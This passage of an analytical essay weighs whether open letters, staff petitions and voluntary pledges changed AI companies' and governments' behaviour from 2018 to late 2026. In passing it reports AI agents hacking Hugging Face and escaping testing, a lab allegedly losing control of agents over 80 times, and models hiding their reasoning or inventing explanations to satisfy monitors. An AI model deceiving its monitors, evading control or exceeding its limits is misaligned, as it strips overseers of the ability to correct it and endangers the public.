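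The statements from the European Commission and Canada that some news outlets reported as replies came before the letter. The EU's Henna Virkkunen had defended the AI Act on the previous Friday, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Canada's Evan Solomon had said in September that he was discussing a "technology stability board" with other G7 countries. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* describes the board as a body that would evaluate AI models. His idea overlaps with the international body the signers called for. Virkkunen's remark suggests that the Commission saw no need for new rules, but it wasn't a rejection of the letter.

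It is also easy to credit a letter with a decision it didn't cause. On 11 October the Trump administration lifted its block on American labs giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. If it had done so three days later, the signers could have claimed the decision as a quick success.

The letter could still affect Canadian policy, because some of its signers are close to the government. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis co-lead research at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and Gillian Hadfield had just joined Prime Minister Mark Carney's AI advisory council. But all three can advise the government directly, so if Canada adopts the signers' proposals, these roles would explain it at least as well as their signatures. Carney had also endorsed the 22 leaders' statement in September, which already proposed a new UN institution and the sharing of incident reports.

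By late November no government had created the international body, but others were asking for similar measures. A House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill and listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including weak controls on testing and containment and no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the list. In Barbados, Guterres also asked for more transparency about serious incidents and near misses. There is no sign that the committee or Guterres was responding to the letter. The committee had heard evidence from developers and former employees, and the breaches alone would lead most people to the same conclusions.

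### Accidents, lobbyists and elections

The breaches are the strongest rival explanation for almost everything that happened in 2026. They came before Sobel's bill, the leaders' statement and the containment letter, and supporters of all three mentioned them. Aguirre predicted something like this in 2024, when he argued that the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had effectively shut down the American nuclear industry and that a similar disaster would do the same to AI. The summer's breaches did much less harm than a disaster would, yet politicians did more about rogue AI in the following three months than in the three years after the pause letter.

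When Sunak talked about extinction in 2023, he was relying on what experts and executives had told him, in letters and in person. ChatGPT's popularity explains why he wanted an AI policy, but not why he talked about extinction, since people mostly used it to write emails and homework. Accidents don't explain it either, because no AI system had broken into a company by then.

An accident also doesn't determine which policy a politician will propose. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policies often pass when a crisis draws attention to a problem that somebody has already prepared a solution for. By September 2026, a hundred parliamentarians had already signed ControlAI's statement, and the group had a bill ready for one of them to introduce. The breaches may explain why Sobel got a hearing, but he was asking for a ban rather than, say, better computer security because of the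 earlier campaign.

Companies also lobby, and with more money. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter asking Governor Newsom to approve it, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it focused on the size of models rather than on how people use them. This was about as good a test of a letter's influence as one can get, because well-informed signers were asking one person for a yes-or-no decision. The signers may have made it harder for Newsom to reject the milder SB 53 a year later, but by then he had his own expert group's advice to follow.

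Elections can undo what letters helped to achieve. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of the developments Aguirre applauded, on his first day back in office in January 2025. In Britain, Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the most powerful models, but the comprehensive AI law that peers expected never arrived after Labour won. ControlAI's signers, including a hundred parliamentarians, were partly asking the government to keep that promise, and they still did not get a government bill.

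## What AI companies did after letters asked them to slow down

AI companies can slow down without a new law. Most of the letters asking them to do so came from outsiders, who can embarrass a company but can withhold little that it needs. Employees can leave, and AI companies compete hard to hire them, so a letter from staff would probably have more effect.

### Six months after the pause letter

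FLI asked labs not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 until at least late September 2023. Google clearly didn't comply, since it announced in May that it was training Gemini, which it hoped would help it catch up with OpenAI. In April, TechCrunch obtained a pitch Anthropic was making to investors, which described spending $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best one then available. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Meta released Llama 2 a week later, though neither was clearly more powerful than GPT-4.

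It is less clear whether OpenAI did what FLI wanted. Sam Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". In May he told the Senate it had no plans to start within six months. This was most of what the letter literally asked for, but he didn't present it as a response. He called an early version of the letter "sort of silly" because it claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5. Almost three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a gap of several months before the next big training run was probably normal. OpenAI also kept building on GPT-4, and Altman said this work raised safety issues the letter had left out.

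Elon Musk registered his AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the pause letter he signed. He announced it in July and released its first chatbot in November. A pause would have helped a newcomer catch up. Musk said he would pause AI if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic, so he wanted to build a safer version himself. He had warned about AI for almost a decade, so his worry was probably real, but he had started preparing to compete before anyone could have refused to pause.

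Tegmark told The Guardian that many executives had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom" in which no company could stop alone. This is the two-laboratory problem, but executives who didn't want a pause also had good reason to tell a campaigner the same thing.

The labs did announce more safety work that summer. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligent AI. In the last week of FLI's six months, Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. FLI can't claim much credit for this policy, since Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI two years earlier partly over safety. But a conditional pause was much closer to FLI's request than anything the labs had published before.

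### Signing a warning and lobbying on the rules

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the CAIS statement on 30 May 2023. Three weeks later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken its AI Act. In a September 2022 paper that TIME obtained from the European Commission, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. It didn't want the Act to treat general-purpose AI as high-risk by default, which would have brought strict requirements. A few days before the CAIS statement, Altman had said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he took that back within two days.

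OpenAI told TIME that European officials had asked for its views, that the draft had changed a lot since then, and that it still supported the EU's goal. It also wrote the paper before ChatGPT existed and eight months before Altman signed the statement, which helps its case. In May 2023 its leaders had proposed an international agency to inspect work on superintelligence, but wanted to leave less capable systems alone. Someone could honestly hold all these positions if they thought that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that its distant successors could kill everyone. But the positions are also very convenient for a company, because it doesn't have to spend anything to comply with rules for systems that don't exist yet.

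California's SB 1047 was a better test because it addressed catastrophic harm from the largest models and came after the statement. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. Anthropic obtained amendments and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both chief executives had signed the same sentence about extinction a year earlier, so their signatures did not predict how their companies would respond to an actual bill.

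### Google's staff and Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, in a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons.

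Google's staff got most of what they wanted within about two months of the letter becoming public. Google could also afford to agree, since it had told them the contract was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails showed that it hoped for as much as $250 million a year. It kept working with the military in other ways, and in February 2025 it dropped the promise about weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, so the staff changed what Google did for several years but didn't stop the technology from being built.

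Later protests at Google were less successful. In April 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins against a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government, which Google shares with Amazon. The next month nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. According to TIME, they were about 5% of the division, and by August they had received no meaningful response. The signers of the Maven letter had also been about 5% of Google's workforce. Since the company, subject and share of staff were similar, other differences must explain the results. By 2024 Google had laid off thousands of people, which made threats to quit less worrying, and the contracts were larger.

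### Thirteen signers and a contract clause

The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 had 13 signers, the fewest of any major AI letter. According to the New York Post (2024), 11 of them were current or former OpenAI employees. The current employees signed anonymously. One of the former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, even though he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth.

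The signers' first request was that companies stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks. OpenAI had already started to do this before the letter came out on 4 June. In mid-May, Vox revealed that departing employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Altman said he was embarrassed, and on 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise. In July, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that his company had used similar clauses in some severance agreements, and said it had been removing them since 1 June, three days before the letter.

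OpenAI changed these contracts because of a news story, and the letter mostly kept up the pressure. But Kokotajlo's refusal to sign one helped make the story possible. He and other former employees influenced OpenAI more through what they had given up and what they told reporters than by signing the letter.

OpenAI first replied to the letter with a bland statement from a spokesperson, who said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest" AI systems. OpenAI later published its internal policy on raising concerns.

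The signers could also claim some influence on whistleblower law, since their letter gave legislators a good example of why protections were necessary. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which is close to one of the letter's requests. In Washington, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationally. However, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had already included whistleblower protections in SB 1047 in February 2024, four months before the letter.

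### A staff letter with the boss's name on it

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Unlike the Google staff or the Right to Warn group, they asked nothing of their employers. They argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Tegmark said executives had told him the same thing privately in 2023. Some personal comments published with the letter went further. John Schulman wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate "even before the USG [US government] gets involved".

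Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders also signed, so Anthropic's staff weren't pressuring a reluctant boss. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company had argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately. The July letter makes the same point in nearly the same words, so Anthropic's staff were endorsing the company's position at least as much as it was endorsing theirs.

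Support was broad, but signers were a small share of each company's staff. Zvi reproduces a launch-day count, using LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division had signed. He notes that the share was much higher among the best-known researchers. Companies would least like to lose these researchers, but none of them was threatening to leave.

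OpenAI endorsed the letter, predicting that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future." The company had used the phrase "at some point" before, and FLI had quoted it back to them in 2023. Nate Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling" and called the words "may need" evasive, though he accepted that getting signatures usually requires such wording. The wording also made the letter easy for companies to endorse, because they could sign on without changing anything they did.

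### A breach, a resignation and a delay

The companies slowed some of their work in the months after the letter. The order of events helps separate the letter's influence from that of other events.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic argues that the world lacks tools for pacing AI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees publish Pacing the Frontier |
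| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and his main rivals agree |
| 26 October | Anthropic tells investors it has delayed a training run |
| 24 November | Axios reports that lab staff fear unreleased models |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the delay publicly |

Altman attributed OpenAI's pause in training to the breach. The day after the letter came out, Zvi wrote that, according to Altman on a recent podcast, the company had already halted at least part of its work. So the letter can't have started that pause.

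The next big public move was Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. Altman, at least, didn't need the essay to persuade him, because he had told his staff earlier that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. All of the labs were agreeing to a shared slowdown, which by Aumann's argument a lab would do even if it intended to race.

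Amodei's 3,800-word essay came four days after Coxon's resignation. According to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times and based on interviews with a dozen employees, AI workers used the resignation to urge executives to pause. One colleague wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, also present the chief executives' agreement as following his resignation. Amodei may have started drafting the essay before Coxon resigned, but the reaction to Coxon at least gave him a reason to publish it that week.

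Coxon said that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had increased his fears. Nine of the employees interviewed said staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had met after the hack to discuss what to do. The hack therefore influenced the September essay in several ways, and would probably have led to a good deal of protest without any letter.

A launch-day copy of the list gives some support to the idea that the letter made it easier to speak up. Coxon, Hubinger, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind had all signed under their own names, and all four warned about AI publicly in the week Coxon resigned. Only about 4% of staff at the three companies had signed, so this isn't a coincidence. But the same convictions could explain both the signature and the warning, and some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

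Anthropic's delay is the clearest case of a company slowing its own training. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents".

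Six days earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) had reported these fears, citing more than two dozen sources. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (IBTimes UK) reported that some insiders wanted all new training to stop. Models had hidden how they reached their answers or made up explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

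Those anonymous employees probably didn't cause the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the documents it filed before its stock market listing, so the decision dates from October at the latest. The September protests, or what staff were seeing in the company's own tests, could still have influenced it. Amodei's denial covers only incidents, and the company could have become nervous without one because it was finding its models harder to understand each month.

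### How much did the delay cost?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new models in September and November. But a false statement to investors carries legal risk, so even this critic believes Anthropic moved something.

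The delay is also small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR, an independent group that Anthropic invited to review its data, which estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, progress that used to take twelve months takes six, or seven and a half with the delay. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though some funds had to buy them because a stock index added the company that day.

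Anthropic's other new rule gives a rough idea of how much competition matters to it. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is willing to wait four to six times as long if its rivals have to wait too. Tegmark's executives were right that competition limits what one company will do, but wrong if they meant that a company can't slow down at all on its own.

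Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. That condition would remove the objection that a pause is infeasible, so readers could see from his answer how much of his opposition depends on China.

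OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits or regulation around the time of Amodei's second essay. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, and labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each one. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The labs had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in the meantime. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that he wanted rules only large companies can afford.

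His charge is plausible, since a fixed cost does hurt small firms more. But Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, which start-ups mostly don't train. The executives could also be both sincere about the danger and pleased that the remedy would burden their competitors.

### Letters that companies organise themselves

Companies use open letters too, often to keep governments from restricting them. In the open-weights letter of July 2026, Microsoft and its co-signers argued that relying on closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find flaws in models they can inspect. Willison notes that they also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Nvidia and Amazon also signed. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest because it sells the chips on which people run open models.

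Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Three days after the letter's date, it published its own position, calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and saying it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. OpenAI could consistently support both this letter and Pacing the Frontier, because the best open models are usually behind the frontier. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so AI development becomes harder to pace as open models become more capable.

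In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, signed a letter asking the EU to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused that week, but in November it proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The letter was at most one cause, because the technical standards that companies needed were late and the US government was also pressing Europe to loosen its rules. Still, the companies came much closer to getting the delay they wanted than the 30,000 people who asked for a pause in AI development. The companies had leverage that people signing an online form lack, because governments want them to invest and employ people.

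### Does leverage predict a response?

The best evidence that leverage matters comes from a letter OpenAI employees signed in November 2023, though it was not about slowing AI down. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The board gave in within two days.

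| Letter | Names | Leverage | Request to the company | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (2023) | Over 30,000 | Publicity | Stop training for six months | No pause in response |
| Project Maven (2018) | About 4,000 | Some resignations | Drop a contract and military work | Let the contract lapse and ruled out weapons until 2025 |
| OpenAI staff (2023) | Over 700 | Threat by nearly everyone to leave | Reinstate Altman | Did so within two days |
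| DeepMind staff (2024) | Nearly 200 | No open threat | End military contracts | Nothing meaningful by August |
| Right to Warn (2024) | 13 | Inside knowledge | Protect staff who speak out | Partly complied, but had begun before the letter |
| Pacing the Frontier (2026) | 1,134 at launch | No open threat | None | Endorsed the letter |

The number of signatories is a very poor predictor of whether companies did what a letter asked. The Superintelligence Statement is an even stronger example, since AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories within weeks and no frontier developer gave up on superintelligence. The signatories' leverage over the company is a better predictor, but the table has only six rows, and the letters with the most leverage also asked for things the company could easily do. Reinstating a popular chief executive required no sacrifice from OpenAI's investors. No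 large group of employees has yet threatened to leave unless their company stops training, so nobody knows whether such a threat would work.

Companies do care about the opinions of people they want to hire. In his second essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they had chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He writes that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. Zvi suspects that some candidates say what they think Anthropic wants to hear. The story also flatters Anthropic, but a few dozen sought-after researchers could plausibly influence a lab more than a hundred thousand strangers.

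In September 2026, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group that wants to organise this kind of pressure. Part of its aim is to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged those who stay in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

Employees would find it harder to win a slowdown by threatening to leave than OpenAI's staff did to win Altman's reinstatement. If a tenth of Anthropic's researchers quit and joined OpenAI, one lab would slow down and another would speed up. They would have to leave the industry or persuade their counterparts elsewhere to act at the same time, so employees face the same coordination problem as the companies. Their leverage may also shrink. Willison mentions that Anthropic already produces 80% of its code with its own AI, and a company that can automate its research will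 have less reason to worry about researchers quitting.

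## Audits of whether companies kept what they signed

Employees who want to hold a company to its safety commitments first need to know whether it has broken them. The same evidence can help them judge whether the company was safety-washing, or signing for show. It isn't conclusive, because a company may break a promise it tried to keep, or keep one that only required what it was already doing.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

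Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked all 16 companies.

The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording. For each company, they read blog posts, technical reports, policies and other documents it had published by the end of 2024, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks and news reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if they found no such evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

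The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on the commitment to secure model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. This commitment has three indicators.

| What the companies promised | Who got the point |
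|---|---|
| Store and work with the weights in a suitably secure environment | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Run a robust programme to detect insider threats | Anthropic |
| Give access only to people whose jobs require it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

In the table, the 16 companies earned eight of a possible 48 points (three each), or 17%, and 11 companies earned none. Wang and colleagues give these figures in their summary, but their detailed scores also award Palantir, a data-analysis company, all three points. That would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies with none. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

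### Zeros that may mean silence

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to tell the public anything. If 80 out of 100 companies restricted access to their weights properly but only 20 of those 80 published evidence of it, an audit of public documents would give 80 companies a zero, even though 60 of them had kept their word. Companies are especially likely to stay silent about security, since describing their defences can help thieves. But at least one company published evidence for each of the three indicators, so the need for secrecy probably doesn't fully explain why most published nothing.

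Some companies also had few private model weights to protect. Several of the 16 mostly don't develop models, and Meta, which scored zero, was publicly releasing the weights of its best models. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for asking companies in very different businesses to make nearly the same commitments.

Other points were easy to get. Fourteen companies got full points for marking AI-generated audio and images, but only eight of the 16 made models that produce them. Most of the others got the points because they had nothing to mark. Excluding that commitment lowers the average score to 47%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, since the White House hadn't explained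 what protecting children would involve.

A high score doesn't show that the pledge changed anything, either, because Wang and colleagues searched for things companies had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before any of them signed. OpenAI, for example, brought in outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4 before releasing it that March. The July signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to compare the same companies before and after, preferably alongside similar companies that never signed.

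The clearest signs of safety-washing are in companies' claims about themselves. Meta said that it met its commitment to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material that anyone could read. Salesforce took credit for paying outsiders to report security flaws, but didn't specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. These are fairly small offences. It's also hard to show that the companies escaped regulation by signing, because three months after the first ones signed, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government.

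### Sixteen frameworks by February

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to audit because they came with a deadline. Signers promised that by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025, they would publish a framework for handling severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves.

METR, the group that later reviewed Anthropic's data, listed 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025. By then 20 companies had signed, so eight were missing from the list. Six of the eight were among the original 16 signatories, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft in time, and it was for future models that the company wasn't yet developing. xAI promised a revised version within three months, by May, but published the final version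 in August.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the week or so before the summit, which is hard to explain without the pledge. This timing is better evidence that signing changed what companies did than anything in the White House audit, although the change was only that they published a document.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies specified how capable a model would have to be for them to pause development, so outsiders can't tell when their promise to stop would apply.

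Google and its critics disagreed about what the Seoul commitments required. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, published a short safety document about three weeks later, and followed it with a fuller one at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its word. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The companies had promised transparency without saying how soon after a release they would provide it, so both sides could claim to be right. Still, the parliamentarians could make the accusation only because Google had signed the commitments.

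### Google's weapons and Anthropic's pause

Sometimes a company changes its promise instead of breaking it. In February 2025, Google removed the list of uses that its AI principles had ruled out, which included weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In a blog post explaining the change, James Manyika, a Google executive, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

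Google's subsidiary DeepMind signed the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, and DeepMind's founders signed as individuals, but Google as a whole never did. The pledge covers only weapons that kill without a human decision, while Google's principles had ruled out weapons more generally. So Google didn't break the pledge by changing its principles, and it could now build many kinds of weapon without breaking it. But Hassabis, one of the founders who signed, helped to announce the change. Since 2023 his division has also included most of Google's AI research, which has made it harder for Google to do military AI work without involving the people who signed the pledge.

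Nobody seems to have audited the 2018 pledge systematically. The closest attempt is a 2019 survey, *Don't Be Evil?*, in which the Dutch peace organisation PAX rated 50 technology companies on their attitude to lethal autonomous weapons. It put Google in the best of its three groups, largely because of the principles that Google later changed. Musk signed the pledge, but in February 2026 Bloomberg reported that his companies SpaceX and xAI had entered a Pentagon contest to develop autonomous drone swarms. This isn't necessarily a breach, because a drone swarm doesn't have to kill without a human decision, but it is much closer to one than most of the pledge's supporters probably expected.

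Anthropic changed a promise that mattered more to people worried about extinction, the conditional pause in its 2023 policy. In a version that took effect on 24 February 2026, it said it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if other companies were "blazing ahead". The company also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model crossed a danger line, and the regulation Anthropic had hoped for hadn't come. It promised regular public risk reports instead.

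These reasons are plausible, but the main one isn't new. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and could have foreseen that pausing alone would help them. It kept the promise while it was unlikely to have to pause, and dropped it as its models approached the point where it might have to. A promise that a signatory can drop this way is barely binding. But the old policy did have some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic added stricter security and protections against misuse when it released Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds.

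As far as outsiders know, Anthropic never paused training while the promise was in force. Nine months after dropping it, the company voluntarily delayed a training run by six weeks. The written policy was a poor guide to the company's behaviour in both periods.

### "We believe each company should"

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is an attempt to get the whole industry to make the same promises. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

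Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains the four layers of control that the signers endorsed:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
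- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditors.

This specifies who must do what more clearly than most signed principles do. But the signers didn't define "frontier model" or set any dates. They also didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, so each company could choose the ones that suited it.

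The Accord's wording is weak too. The signers wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that screens foreign investments for security risks argues that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody can show that such a statement is false. A company could ignore all four layers and still believe that companies should have them. The signers used "will" only when they promised to meet regularly. The negotiator also considers the Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

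The negotiator's criticism of the verbs is a little harsh. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* also quotes a firmer line from the signers, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". They did make a promise, but there is no penalty for breaking it. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing aspect". The negotiator's more important objection is that companies still have the same commercial incentives to keep testing ever more capable models, which firmer wording wouldn't change.

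Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the Accord as a starting point for industry-wide standards, and the signers acknowledged that it might make sense to turn its steps into law later. His view gained some support on 3 December, when officials met the companies and finally set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January. In the new year, anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, which would have been of little use in October, before there was a deadline.

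Having an auditor doesn't guarantee a good audit. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that the Accord needs rules for auditors so that those who do the work properly aren't undercut by those who don't. The worry is reasonable when the company pays for the audit and can choose the auditor, though auditors also have an interest in rules that keep out cheaper competitors.

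### Can a government punish a broken promise?

A voluntary promise may have legal consequences if breaking it misleads people. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has long used this power against those that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier settlement over such promises. By the same reasoning, a company that publicly promises outside audits and doesn't arrange them could be deceiving its customers. The FTC has opened an investigation of the AI industry, but it hasn't brought such a case over the Accord.

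In a similar effort, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that the company actually ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also claims that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

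The state argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't depend on what the company promised. Its second argument does involve the company's assurances, because it relies on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

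None of these claims has been through a trial. The attack also happened two months before the Accord, so it can't have breached the Accord. But if California wins on the second argument, lawyers will read every safety pledge as a possible basis for a lawsuit.

Such a case would be harder to bring over the Accord. "We believe each company should" is an opinion, and a prosecutor would have to show that the signers didn't hold it. "Committed to doing this" is more useful, but a company that meant it and then failed hasn't necessarily deceived anyone. Companies may do more to firm up the promise through their own later statements. When OpenAI announced its outside assessors in November, it used plainer language than anything in the Accord, referring to "our commitments under the White House Accord", under which "we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's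 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Lawsuits like this could also make companies more careful about what they promise than about what they do. If courts can punish companies for breaking precise pledges but not vague ones, company lawyers will recommend vague ones. Wang and colleagues want commitments that name a goal and the evidence that would show it was met. Companies will probably resist such commitments more once that evidence can be used against them in court.

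### Employee-like access

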